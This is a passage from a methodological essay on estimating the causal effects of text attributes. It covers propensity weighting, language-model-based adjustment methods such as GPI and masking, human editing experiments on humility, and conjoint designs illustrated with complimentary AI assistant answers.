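Rewriting twice leaves some off-target changes, such as the 40 extra words that came with added jargon. A researcher can try to subtract the effect of the extra words afterwards, or pay people to write better pairs.

Researchers can easily subtract the effect of an unintended change if they know what else changed and the size of that change varies. In the jargon example, jargon lowered a rating by 3 points and every 10 extra words raised it by 1. Suppose some rewrites add 40 words and others only 10. Ratings then rise by 1 point for the longer rewrites and fall by 2 for the shorter ones. A straight line through these two results reaches −3 at zero extra words, which is the effect of jargon alone. If every rewrite adds exactly 40 words, there is only one result, so the researcher can't fit a line to separate the effect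 of jargon from that of length.

However, most off-target changes are not on any list, so statisticians have looked for ways to adjust for everything in a text at once by having a computer summarise it.

### Comparing texts with similar numbers

The simplest numerical summary of a text counts how often each word occurs. A topic model condenses these counts into shares, such as 30% about guns and 10% about family. A language model can produce an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that also reflects word order and context. Let $V$ be whichever summary the researcher uses. The researcher aims to compare texts with similar values of $V$ that differ in the target attribute $W$.

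One way to do this is to estimate each text's propensity score, $e(V) = P(W=1 \mid V)$, which is the chance that a text with summary $V$ has the attribute. The researcher then weights each text with the attribute by $1/e(V)$ and each text without it by $1/(1-e(V))$. In the confounded set of campaign advertisements, 20% of those that focus on policy are negative, so each negative policy advertisement counts 5 times (1/0.2). Among the other advertisements, 60% are negative, so each negative one counts 1.67 times (1/0.6). After weighting, half of the negative advertisements and half of the non-negative ones focus on policy. Average turnout is 37% for negative advertisements and 45% for non-negative ones. The difference of −8 percentage points is the true effect.

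Outcome regression works differently. The researcher fits a model $m_1(V)$ that predicts responses to texts with the attribute and a model $m_0(V)$ for texts without it, applies both models to every text, and averages the difference. Several of the estimators below combine this with weighting:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_1(V_i) - m_0(V_i) + \frac{W_i\,(R_i - m_1(V_i))}{e(V_i)} - \frac{(1-W_i)\,(R_i - m_0(V_i))}{1-e(V_i)}\right]$$

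Here $R_i$ is a reader's response to text $i$. The two fractions use the weights to correct the regression's errors, so with enough data the estimate is right as long as either the regression or the propensity model is right.

The adjustment works only if $V$ includes policy focus but not the attack. Counting words like "taxes" and "schools" may be enough. If $V$ also counts "liar", the propensity scores approach 0 or 1, and overlap fails.

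Neubrander and colleagues describe the ideal summary by how well someone could guess the attribute from it. Someone who knew only whether each advertisement focused on policy would do best by guessing that the policy ads were positive and the others negative, and would be wrong 30% of the time. If the best guess from $V$ is wrong more often than that, $V$ is missing some of the confounding, and if it is wrong less often, $V$ has picked up the attack itself. In a real study, researchers don't know what error rate to compare against.

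### Training a language model to summarise

Much of the later work responds to two methods. Pryzant and colleagues introduced TextCause in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2021), and Gui and Veitch introduced the TI estimator in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022).

According to Tierney and colleagues, who tested both methods, each starts with the small language model DistilBERT and trains it further to predict readers' responses, separately for texts with and without the attribute. The assumption is that a summary of the text good enough to predict responses will contain whatever influences them. TextCause then applies outcome regression. Gui and Veitch add propensity scores, which they estimate from only two numbers per text, the predicted responses with and without the attribute. Because this summary is so small, it should reveal little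 about whether the text has the attribute.

Neither method has done well in later tests, and TextCause has failed in two opposite ways. Tierney and colleagues point out that its published code also trains DistilBERT to predict the target attribute, although the paper says otherwise. When they ran TextCause with that part of the code in place, its estimates were near zero even when there was a real effect, probably because the summary had encoded the attribute. Neubrander and colleagues ran TextCause without that part, and most of its estimates were close to the unadjusted difference in means. Nothing in the training had encouraged the summary to keep the confounders.

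### Using the generating model's internal state

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, avoid training a language model at all. A model that writes a text already represents it internally, and with an open model anyone can read off that representation. They call their method GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI):

1. An open model such as Llama 3 writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word.
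2. The researcher saves the model's internal state at the last token, which for the smallest Llama 3 is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A neural network condenses this list and uses the result to predict responses, separately for texts with and without the attribute.
4. Another model estimates propensity scores from the condensed list, and the formula above gives the effect.

The training in step 3 never rewards the network for predicting the attribute. Because the model can repeat any text, the method also works for pairs written by people or by a closed model.

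If the researcher turns off random sampling, the internal state fully determines the text, so that state must contain every attribute of the text. This is guaranteed only for the complete state, which has one list of numbers for every token. Imai and Nakamura find that keeping only the last list generally works well, but it could lose details of a long text.

The key assumption is separability, which means that the target attribute could be changed without changing any other attribute that affects readers. Imai and Nakamura illustrate it with short sentences. "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" with the profession unchanged, so gender and profession are separable. But changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his". If the study is about the title and readers also respond to the pronoun, separability fails. Similarly, refusal and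 helpfulness are not separable when a response can't both refuse a request and help the user.

They tested GPI on 4,000 biographies of invented politicians written by Llama 3. They computed the responses from a formula, so they knew the true effect. In one version, the attribute was military service, and the confounders were sentiment and whether the biography was about politics and education. In the other, the attribute and the main confounder were two topics that shared most of their typical words, so they were hardly separable. The table gives the results for moderate confounding. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points.

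| Estimator | Average error, separable | Intervals containing the truth | Average error, not separable | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 7.95 | 0% | 4.39 | 0% |
| Pryzant and colleagues | 3.44 | 5% | 7.56 | 0% |
| Gui and Veitch | 2.09 | 92% | 12.1 | 6% |
| GPI, new texts | −1.07 | 95% | 6.70 | 0% |
| GPI, repeated texts | −1.05 | 93% | 5.90 | 0% |

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and GPI's intervals did so approximately when the attribute was separable. When the attribute was not separable, GPI did worse than making no adjustment. This failure could be detected because many of the propensity scores were close to zero, so Imai and Nakamura recommend plotting them.

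They also reanalysed two experiments that Fong and Grimmer ran with human readers. In the experiment on candidates' biographies, GPI estimated that mentioning military service raised ratings by 4.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their version of Gui and Veitch's method gave an implausible 45.7 points, and their version of Pryzant and colleagues' method gave −4.3.

The Hong Kong experiment is a better test because its randomly assembled texts provide a trustworthy estimate to compare with. The original estimates of the commitment argument's effect were 5.2 points in 2019 and 2.7 in 2020. GPI's were 6.2 and 2.0, while the methods that use BERT, the model family DistilBERT belongs to, gave 26.6 and 24.4 for 2019. But random assembly had already removed most of the confounding, so the comparison mainly shows that GPI distorts estimates little when little adjustment is needed.

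GPI can also analyse choices between two texts. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *GenAI-Powered Inference*, reanalysed 13,268 judgments in which people read a political argument for a policy and one against it, and said which was more persuasive or whether they were equal. The 336 arguments covered 12 policy issues and used 14 kinds of rhetoric. In simplified form, with ties left out, the model is

$$P(\text{argument } 1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\mu(W_1,B_1) - \mu(W_2,B_2)\big)$$

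where $\mu$ is an argument's strength, $W$ its kind of rhetoric and $B$ its other attributes. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a neural network estimating $\mu$ from the internal state. Appeals to authority were the most persuasive, and personal attacks made an argument less persuasive. Internal states from three different models gave similar estimates, which is reassuring. The intervals were also much narrower than in the original analysis. That is harder to interpret, because each kind of rhetoric appeared in only 24 texts, and the original model had made an explicit allowance for the quirks of individual texts.

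### Subtracting the attribute from the summary

If a good embedding reveals the attribute, a natural response is to remove the attribute from the embedding. Feldman and colleagues did this for the comments they had generated by steering. They used residualization, which means they predicted each number in the embedding from the attribute and kept only the prediction error. A cruder version drops the direction in which the embeddings vary most, which in their data contained much of the information about the attribute.

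They prove that the remaining bias is at most $2L\delta$. Here $\delta$ measures how much the other attributes still differ between the two groups among texts with the same residualized summary, and $L$ is how strongly responses react to such differences. The guarantee requires $\delta$ to be small, but a researcher can't measure $\delta$ without knowing the other attributes.

In simulations with a true effect of 5, adjusting for the raw embeddings gave average errors of about 4. Adjusting for residualized embeddings instead reduced the errors to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model. These figures are for features that steering changed reliably. For the other features, the average error with one of the three models was 379.

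In the advertisement example, policy focus can be scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. Subtracting each group's average score, 0.25 for negative advertisements and 0.67 for the rest, makes the new scores average zero in both groups. A linear regression that controls for them therefore gives −10.7 points, the same estimate as without adjustment. A more flexible method could recover the policy focus from the new scores. But these are always 0.75 or −0.25 for negative advertisements and 0.33 or −0.67 for the others, so the method could also tell which advertisements are negative, and overlap would fail again.

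Neubrander and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation using LEACE, a technique that removes all linear traces of a concept from a representation. The true effect was 0.5, and the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.110. When they applied LEACE first, the estimates from regression, weighting and the two combined were all still too high by 0.110, because removing everything that goes along with the attribute also removes the confounders.

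This objection is serious for counterfactual pairs. If adding jargon always adds 40 words, the attribute predicts length perfectly, and residualization deletes the length difference from the summary. Readers still see the 40 words, so their effect stays in the estimate. Feldman and colleagues' simulations could not reveal this problem because they computed the responses from the residualized embeddings, so any side effect that residualization had deleted could not influence the simulated readers. The simulations do show that adjusting for raw embeddings is a mistake, but they are weak evidence that residualization removes the bias from steering's side effects.

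### Hiding the words that carry the attribute

Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the attribute before the computer summarises the text. Their method, masking, suits attributes that a word list can define, such as hedging. For a topic model, they delete every listed word and summarise the rest. They assume that, among texts with the same other attributes, the remaining words don't help predict whether the deleted words were present. They prove that, under this assumption, the summary can't separate texts with the attribute from those without it any better than the other attributes do, and overlap remains.

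With DistilBERT, the method replaces each listed word with a blank marker, because deleting words makes sentences harder for a language model to use. The blanks can also reveal the attribute, for example if only hedged texts contain them. The method therefore uses blanks only during training and estimates the effect from the original texts. Training also penalises propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9.

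In the simulation with topic models, weighting on the full text had an average error of 0.090, and deleting the listed words first reduced it to 0.009. The share of texts with extreme propensity scores fell from 99.98% to 1.7%. A harder test used real Amazon reviews of health products with simulated purchase outcomes. The attribute was whether the wording was positive or negative. The average errors were as follows.

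| Estimator | Yes/no outcome, weak confounding | Yes/no outcome, strong confounding | Numerical outcome, weak confounding | Numerical outcome, strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.151 | 0.235 | 0.606 | 1.060 |
| TextCause | 0.153 | 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.778 |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores capped | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Masking | 0.029 | 0.100 | −0.043 | −0.067 |

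Masking had the smallest average error in every column, but with a yes/no outcome and strong confounding it still left more than 40% of the original bias. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked text, which probably helped, because the masking hid none of them. They also report that with masking, 87% to 98% of texts had propensity scores in the acceptable range, compared with at most 6% for Gui and Veitch's method. But their training penalises scores outside that range, so the figure is weaker evidence of overlap than it would be for an estimator without the penalty.

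They also applied masking to 8,000 complaints to a US consumer protection agency. Companies responded on time to hedged complaints 3.3 percentage points less often than to confident ones. After masking, the difference was 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3, so hedging itself may have no effect.

The word list is the main limitation. A researcher can list hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might", but can't capture flattery with a list of words. If an answer goes on to admire the user's insight, deleting "great question" would still leave plenty of flattery to be reflected in the summary.

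### Writers, editors and evaluators

All these methods are meant to reconstruct a comparison that nobody made. Tierney and colleagues had people make such a comparison in an experiment on intellectual humility in political arguments. They defined humility as respecting other people's beliefs, considering counterarguments, and admitting uncertainty and the limits of one's own knowledge.

The experiment used a separate group of people for each task. Writers learned the definition of humility and practised on example statements, identifying the humble ones and marking the words that made them humble. The examples were never about the topic they would write on. Each writer then gave an opinion on gun control, climate change or immigration in at least four sentences, either with or without humility. They produced 176 humble texts and 167 written without humility.

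Editors went through similar training. They had to reverse a text's humility while keeping everything else the same, and they could copy and paste the original so that even its typos survived. Most texts went to several editors. The final set had 1,830 texts, of which nearly 1,500 were edited versions, or more than four per original. A separate group of 1,400 evaluators, who took no part in the writing or editing, gave 6,994 evaluations on five-point scales.

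Each original and its edits form a family. If $\bar R_{i1}$ is the average rating of the humble texts in family $i$, and $\bar R_{i0}$ the average rating of the others, the estimator is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar R_{i1} - \bar R_{i0}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of families. As with a simple pair, whatever the texts share cancels out. It doesn't matter if gun control texts get more edits than others, because the comparison never leaves the family. Tierney and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if every edit reverses the target attribute and changes nothing else that affects readers, and if chance decides who evaluates which text.

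Several editors have an advantage over a single model. Each editor's quirks affect only a few texts and tend to average out across editors, whereas a model that overuses the word "foolish" will do so throughout. The editors also changed texts in both directions, and 51% of the originals were humble, so the effects of editing itself almost cancel, as they do with single rewrites of a balanced dataset.

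To audit the edits, Tierney and colleagues taught evaluators about humility after they had given their ratings, then asked them to score other texts for it from 0 to 100. The researchers removed the roughly 6% of edits that had moved humility in the wrong direction and any originals left without an edit. That left 1,682 texts and 6,195 evaluations. The audit did not test whether anything besides humility had changed.

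The paper's printed example suggests that human editing sometimes changed more than the humility of a text. The writer of the original demands that gun control pass "immediately", but the humble version says "soon", which makes the demand weaker as well as less certain. The text also grows from 25 words to 38, partly by adding "I'm no expert", a phrase that appears in two of the six training statements. Human editors can evidently pick up shared habits too, in this case perhaps from their instructions.

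### What humility did to the arguments

| Evaluators' rating, on a five-point scale | Effect of humility | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| Informative | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to the evaluator | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to someone undecided | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Well articulated | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Enjoyable to talk to the author | +0.03 | 0.07 |

Humble arguments seemed much less aggressive, but also slightly less informative and less persuasive. Tierney and colleagues suggest that humble language may undermine an argument's authority and conviction. They compare the result to negative advertising, which works even though people dislike it.

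The effect on aggressiveness is large and clear. The effects on informativeness and persuasiveness are small, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six outcomes. Their cause is also unclear. Readers may find the same facts less informative when the author sounds unsure, which would be an effect of humility. But editors may also have dropped or weakened facts while adding qualifications, an off-target change that could also lower persuasiveness.

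### Do simple word counts do better?

Because the families give a trusted estimate, Tierney and colleagues could use the same texts to test adjustment methods. They created confounding by selecting texts according to how respectful evaluators had found them, and by raising the ratings of respectful texts and lowering those of disrespectful ones. They also added an artificial effect of humility. They then tested whether each method could recover the effect from the altered data without information about which texts belonged to the same family, and repeated this 100 times.

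Weighting by word counts consistently gave estimates within the range of the trusted ones. Outcome regression on the same counts did not, so using word counts doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. TextCause found no effect, and the TI estimates were similar to the unadjusted difference in means. For the aggressiveness ratings, 33% of the TI propensity scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 17% for word counts.

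This is good evidence that a more powerful summary can make an estimate worse, but weaker evidence that word counts work in general. The confounder was respectfulness, which particular words may signal quite well, and both language-model methods used DistilBERT, which is tiny by current standards.

The choice of respectfulness also causes a problem, because the definition of humility that the editors learned includes respect for other people's beliefs. Making a text humbler probably also made it more respectful. If so, the trusted estimate includes some of the bonus that Tierney and colleagues added for respect, and a method that correctly adjusted for respect would look wrong by comparison.

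The benchmark did not include GPI, but Tierney and colleagues criticise GPI on other grounds. By their account, a 2024 version required the confounders to take up fewer dimensions of the model's internal state than the target attribute does. They object that nobody can test this requirement, because language models are black boxes. The June 2026 version instead requires separability and confounders that are much simpler than the whole text, the latter of which is easy to accept.

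The criticism still applies in a milder form, because propensity scores can expose some failures of separability, but acceptable scores don't prove that it holds or that the network has captured every confounder. Human editing also depends on separability, since the editor must be able to change the target attribute alone. But an editor who has to turn "her" into "his" will notice the problem, and anyone can read the two versions afterwards. With GPI, the same problem would show up only as a pattern in the scores.

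### When is human editing worth its cost?

Human editing costs far more than the $60 that Reber and colleagues paid for two rewrites of 25,000 reviews, and every editor needs training. There is little reason to pay for human editing when the attribute fits in a separate sentence, such as a compliment, because a program can insert that sentence. A developer who wants to know how readers will react to an assistant's own rewrites doesn't need human editing either, since users will see those same rewrites.

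The case is stronger for an attribute that runs through a whole text, such as humility or tone, especially if the expected effect is small. A rewriting model's habits could easily produce an effect of 0.16 on a five-point scale. A model's style is also a reason to avoid its texts in studies of how people respond to each other's writing.

Researchers can use more than one method in a study. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking separability by having a person or a model change only the target attribute in existing texts, collecting new responses, and comparing the estimates. A researcher with thousands of machine-written pairs could do this with human edits of a small random sample. If the two estimates agree, the model's writing habits probably have little effect on the result. If they disagree, the human pairs are more trustworthy, provided someone has checked whether the edits changed anything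 besides the target attribute.

That check is necessary because human edits, like a model's, can have opposite side effects in the two directions. Admitting uncertainty usually takes extra words, so the humble versions will tend to be longer, and using several editors per text won't average this out. The researcher can ask some editors to keep the length constant, or record the change in length and, if it varies enough between pairs, adjust for it as in the jargon example. Editors also have to do the work themselves, because pasting the text into a chatbot would reintroduce the model's side effects and cost more than using the model directly.

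## What do conjoint experiments teach about varying many attributes at once?

Rewriting twice, adjusting statistically and paying editors are all ways to reduce bias when an attempt to change one attribute also changes others. Researchers who run conjoint experiments instead show people profiles, such as descriptions of cars or political candidates, and deliberately vary every attribute at random. Because the other attributes vary at random, they don't systematically accompany the target attribute, so they don't bias the estimate of its effect.

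### From part-worths to average effects

Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s to learn how buyers trade one feature of a product against another. Green and Srinivasan, in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), describe it as "decompositional": consumers give overall judgments of several products, and the researcher works backwards to the value of each feature, its part-worth. In the simplest model, the value of a product to one person is the sum

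$$U(a_1,\dots,a_L) = u_1(a_1) + \dots + u_L(a_L)$$

where $a_l$ is the level of attribute $l$, such as a fuel economy of 30 miles per gallon, and $u_l(a_l)$ is its part-worth.

Inferring preferences from people's overall judgments can reveal ones they don't report. Green and Srinivasan cite a study in which business students ranked salary sixth in importance when asked directly, but it came first in the weights from a conjoint analysis. People may be just as reluctant to say that they enjoy flattery.

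The marketing version relied on strong assumptions, though. Companies wanted to predict how customers would react to new products, usually estimated a separate model for each customer, and could show each one only a few profiles. The average commercial study had 16 profiles with eight attributes at three levels each, so each customer's model had 17 numbers to estimate (two per attribute and a constant) from 16 answers. Researchers typically assumed that attributes don't interact, so a low price is worth the same in a good car as in a bad one. Green and Srinivasan report that models with interactions often predicted worse, because the extra realism didn't make up for the lost precision. Worse predictions are a good reason to leave interactions out of a forecast, but they don't show that interactions are absent.

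Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), adapted the method for political science to estimate the causal effect of each attribute without assuming anything about how people combine attributes. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans saw pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and chose one from each pair. For every candidate, a computer independently drew a random value for each of eight attributes, including age, religion, income and profession. These attributes can combine into 186,624 different candidates, but participants rated only 3,466, too few to estimate the appeal of each one.

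Hainmueller and colleagues instead defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the mean change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one of its attributes changes, averaged over a stated distribution of everything else. Let $Y(w,b,c)$ be 1 if a person chooses a profile with level $w$ of the target attribute and other attributes $b$ over a rival with attributes $c$, and 0 if not. Then

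$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{b,\,c}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(1,b,c)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,b,c)]\big)\,P(b,c)$$

The formula closely resembles Fong and Grimmer's average treatment effect for texts. But a conjoint researcher chooses the other attributes and how common each combination is, whereas the researcher in Fong and Grimmer's setting knows neither.

### A difference in means

Suppose researchers show readers 200 pairs of answers from an AI assistant. For every answer, one coin flip decides whether it opens with a compliment and another decides whether it is accurate. The invented results below give the number of wins for each kind of answer.

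| | Accurate | Inaccurate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a compliment | 66 out of 100 | 26 out of 100 | 92 out of 200 (46%) |
| Without a compliment | 68 out of 100 | 40 out of 100 | 108 out of 200 (54%) |
| All | 134 out of 200 (67%) | 66 out of 200 (33%) | 200 out of 400 |

The AMCE of a compliment is 46% − 54%, or −8 percentage points. The same choices give an AMCE for accuracy of 67% − 33%, or +34 points. Regressing the choices on both attributes gives the same estimates. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) points out that this regression doesn't require preferences to be additive, because the random draws make the attributes independent of each other.

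Hainmueller and colleagues prove that the difference in means is unbiased if the researcher draws the target attribute independently of all the others and three assumptions hold:

1. Stability and no carryover: a person's choice within a pair depends only on that pair, and not on the pairs they see before or after it.
2. No profile-order effects: swapping the positions of the two profiles doesn't change which one the person chooses.
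3. Randomization: chance decides the attributes of each profile, and every combination the study covers has some chance of appearing.

The researcher can guarantee the third assumption and test the other two by splitting the data. Hainmueller and colleagues ran these tests on a second experiment, in which Americans saw five pairs of imaginary immigrants and chose which of each pair to admit to the United States. Immigrants who used an interpreter were 16 percentage points less likely to be chosen than those who spoke fluent English. The penalty stayed between 13 and 19 points in all five rounds, and it was 15 points for the first profile in a pair and 17 for the second, so neither assumption seems to have failed.

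Carryover is a bigger worry with flattering texts, because someone who has read compliments in five answers may find the sixth insincere. If the effect of flattery does change from round to round, the researcher can still use each person's first choice but has to discard the rest, which is most of the data.

### What a single pair leaves out

Hainmueller and colleagues give another example of aliasing, a study in which Brader, Valentino and Suhay changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together in a news article. A stricter design changes a single word, as Hainmueller and Hiscox did when they asked people whether the United States should admit more "low-skilled" or "high-skilled" immigrants.

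A counterfactual pair that differs in one word isolates a difference about as well as any pair can, but it draws attention to that word. If two answers are identical except for a compliment, readers can easily guess what the study is about, and some will reject the compliment to avoid looking vain. When the answers also differ in accuracy and length, readers have other reasons for their choice. Hainmueller and colleagues think this may make people more candid about sensitive preferences.

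As with the campaign advertisements, a single pair also can't show whether an effect depends on the rest of the text. In the table above, a compliment takes 2 points off an accurate answer and 14 off an inaccurate one. The conjoint data gives both figures and the difference between them, which Hainmueller and colleagues call the average component interaction effect. Here it is −2 − (−14), or 12 points.

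In Hainmueller and colleagues' immigrant experiment, doctors were 22 percentage points more likely to be chosen than janitors among immigrants with no plans to look for work, but only 7 points more likely among those who already had a contract with an employer. They suggest that people use the profession to judge whether someone without a job will need public benefits. This is plausible, but each estimate has a standard error of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so chance could explain it.

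Average effects are much easier to estimate. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022) reanalysed the immigrant experiment in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* and report that its nine attributes allow more than 1.4 million profiles. Participants judged about 14,000 of these, or 1%. But each of the four levels of English appeared in roughly 3,500 profiles, and the AMCE compares these large groups.

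### Can the average contradict the majority?

The AMCE combines how many people prefer an attribute with how much weight they give it. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that it can therefore point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when everyone chooses rationally. So a positive AMCE doesn't establish that most people prefer the attribute, although people often read it that way.

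An example with three readers shows how this happens. Separate coin flips decide whether each answer they see is accurate, whether it is well organised, and whether it opens with a compliment. Ana dislikes compliments so much that she always chooses the answer without one, and considers accuracy and organisation only if both answers have a compliment or neither does. Ben and Carla choose the more accurate answer, or the better organised one if accuracy is equal, and they choose the one with a compliment only if the answers are equal on both. All three choose at random between answers with identical attributes.

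When Ana judges, an answer with a compliment loses to every rival without one and wins half the time against rivals that also have one, so it wins 25% of the time overall. When Ben judges, accuracy or organisation decides three quarters of the comparisons, so the compliment makes no difference in those. In the remaining quarter, the compliment raises the answer's chance of winning from 25% to 75%.

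| | Prefers, all else equal | Wins with a compliment | Wins without | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No compliment | 25% | 75% | −50 |
| Ben | Compliment | 56.25% | 43.75% | +12.5 |
| Carla | Compliment | 56.25% | 43.75% | +12.5 |
| Average | | 45.8% | 54.2% | −8.3 |

The AMCE is negative, although two of the three readers like compliments. If the readers instead compared a counterfactual pair, the version with the compliment would win two votes to one.

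Ana counts four times as much as Ben because a compliment changes her choices four times as often. "Intensity" in this debate therefore means how often an attribute outweighs the others, and that depends on which others the researcher varies. The same three readers would produce these results in three different experiments:

| What varies | Effect for Ana | Effect for Ben and for Carla | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
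| Compliment only | −50 | +50 | +16.7 |
| Compliment and accuracy | −50 | +25 | 0 |
| Compliment, accuracy and organisation | −50 | +12.5 | −8.3 |

Defenders of the AMCE accept this arithmetic but reply that the majority's preference about a single attribute rarely matters, because real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but handedness would almost never decide their vote, so its AMCE and its effect on an election would both be close to zero. An attribute's AMCE equals its average effect on a candidate's expected vote share, whatever the voters' preferences, provided that the experiment resembles the election. The same problem also arises outside conjoint experiments. A drug can have a positive average effect by saving a few lives while giving most patients mild side effects.

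Both sides seem right, and much of the dispute is about how to word a result. Reporting −8.3 as "readers dislike compliments", for example, would be wrong about Ben and Carla. A developer who wants an assistant to win more votes on a site like Chatbot Arena, where rival answers differ in many ways, needs the AMCE. To learn how many users would welcome a compliment, the developer should instead show people the same answer with and without one, side by side. Conjoint data is poorly suited to that question because each person makes only a few choices.

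The size of an AMCE is also easy to misread. When one answer contains a compliment and the other doesn't, the three readers choose the answer with the compliment 41.7% of the time and the one without it 58.3%, a gap of 16.7 points. The AMCE is half of that because it measures success against all rivals, half of which also contain a compliment.

### When an effect near zero hides a preference

When only compliments and accuracy varied, the AMCE of a compliment was exactly zero, even though compliments influenced all three readers. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, warn that researchers often treat a narrow confidence interval around zero as proof that an attribute has little influence. They cite Hainmueller and colleagues themselves, who wrote that candidates' income "does not matter much". Such an interval shows only that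 the average effect is small, and opposite effects may have cancelled out across readers or profiles.

Ham and colleagues propose a test of whether an attribute matters in any way at all. Called the conditional randomization test, it uses the fact that the researcher knows exactly how the computer drew the attributes:

1. Choose a measure of how strongly the choices depend on the attribute, including through interactions. A machine-learning model can supply one.
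2. Draw the attribute again for every profile, by the same random procedure as in the experiment, and leave the choices and the other attributes as they are.
3. Calculate the measure again, and repeat the last two steps many times.
4. Find how often the redrawn data gives a value at least as large as the real data does. Counting the real data as one of the draws, this share is the p-value.

If the attribute influences no one, the real draw is one random draw among many, so its value should not stand out. The p-value is therefore valid no matter how small the sample is or how badly the machine-learning model fits. A poor model only makes the test less likely to detect a real influence.

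Ham and colleagues applied the test to two published null results. In the immigrant experiment, Mexico and several European countries had similar AMCEs, and the original analysis found little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. Using the new test, Ham and colleagues showed that people treated Mexican and European immigrants differently. The other null result came from Ono and Burden, who had 1,583 participants each judge ten pairs of candidates and found that a candidate's gender affected choices for president but not for Congress. Ham and colleagues found evidence that it affected choices for Congress too.

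These results show that the attributes matter to someone in some circumstances. The p-value doesn't show how much they matter, to whom, or in which direction, and in a large sample even a trivial influence could produce a small p-value. To study whom the attributes influence, Goplerud and colleagues sort participants into groups that respond to them in similar ways. In the immigrant data, they found a group with relatively high prejudice that appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries such as Iraq. A developer who finds that compliments have no average effect could use the same method to look for users who like them and users who dislike them.

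### What changes when a profile becomes prose

Most conjoint experiments present profiles as tables. A cell such as "used interpreter" has the same wording in every profile, and the computer can replace it without changing the other cells. Marketing researchers have also tried paragraphs, but Green and Srinivasan found in 1990 that profile cards with terse descriptions were far more popular. A conjoint experiment needs many profiles, and a person had to write each paragraph.

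Language models have removed that obstacle. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents GenerativeConjoint, a free platform that can turn profiles into tables, short texts or images. For texts, the researcher writes a general prompt, and the platform adds the attributes assigned to the profile. GPT-4o mini then typically writes three to five sentences, which participants see on a card beside the rival text. Brauner notes that researchers can also use some attributes to control the text's style, for example to study which ways of communicating are persuasive. A study of flattery or hedging would need this option.

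The platform can assign attributes as precisely as a table can, but how they are expressed still depends on the model. Its text may put one attribute first and mention another in passing, or add a detail that nobody assigned. Hainmueller and colleagues could randomize the order of the rows in their tables and check whether position mattered. In a generated paragraph, the order also depends on the model, which may always put the price last.

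Some additions come from hints that researchers attach to an attribute in GenerativeConjoint. Only the model receives these hints. In Brauner's example, the hint for high screen brightness gives a brightness figure and says that the screen is suitable for use in direct sunlight. If the model mentions sunlight whenever brightness is high, participants may choose the device because they can use it outdoors. Randomizing brightness can't separate the effect of brightness from the effect of suitability for outdoor use, because both change together.

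Other additions affect only one text. The platform generates a single text for each profile, so an odd phrase influences every participant who sees that profile. Brauner acknowledges that this is a systematic error and suggests generating several texts per profile and assigning them at random. This would average out accidents of wording, but not an addition that appears in every text, such as a mention of sunlight.

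Brauner also says that the platform has no automated check of whether a text matches its profile, so the researcher has to read every text. The platform exports all prompts and texts, so readers of the published study can check them too. Its first demonstration used images, so it doesn't show how well the text option works. Fifty-five people in the UK made 440 choices between pictures of care robots, and the robot's size had the largest influence. Participants saw no labels, and the follow-up questions covered matters such as how clear the pictures were and how easily people could imagine having the technology at home, so it remains uncertain whether people saw a "medium" robot as medium.

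GenerativeConjoint also chooses profiles differently from the way Hainmueller and colleagues recommend. It selects a set that makes the estimates for separate attributes precise, much as marketing researchers did. A researcher interested in interactions would do better to draw profiles at random.

Because the instruction is randomly assigned, the difference in means still correctly estimates the instruction's effect, which is how people's choices change when a researcher asks this model for high brightness. A company that plans to give the same model the same instruction may need only that estimate. But the difference estimates the effect of the attribute itself only if the instruction changes nothing else that readers care about.

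Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong experiment avoided most of this problem by having a computer assemble texts from prewritten arguments. This method works for adding a compliment, an example or a warning, but not for changing attributes such as tone or technical vocabulary, which affect every sentence.

### A factorial set of rewrites

For attributes like these, researchers could combine rewriting with a conjoint design. A model would write a version of each base text for every combination of several attributes, instead of just two versions. Jargon and length, for example, would give four versions: plain and short, plain and long, technical and short, and technical and long. The model should write all of them directly from the base text, including the version closest to the original, so that they share any quirks of the model's writing. As in Tierney and colleagues' experiment on humility, the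 analysis would compare only versions of the same base text.

The researcher would record both the attributes assigned to each version and the attributes it actually has. Word counts and lists of technical terms can measure some of the actual attributes. A separate group of readers would rate the others as they perceive them, without being told what the model was asked to do.

The earlier example shows why both records are useful. In it, jargon lowers a rating by 3 points and every 10 extra words raise it by 1. Suppose the model now receives a target length for every version but still writes 20 words too many whenever it uses jargon.

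| | Asked for 150 words | Asked for 190 words |
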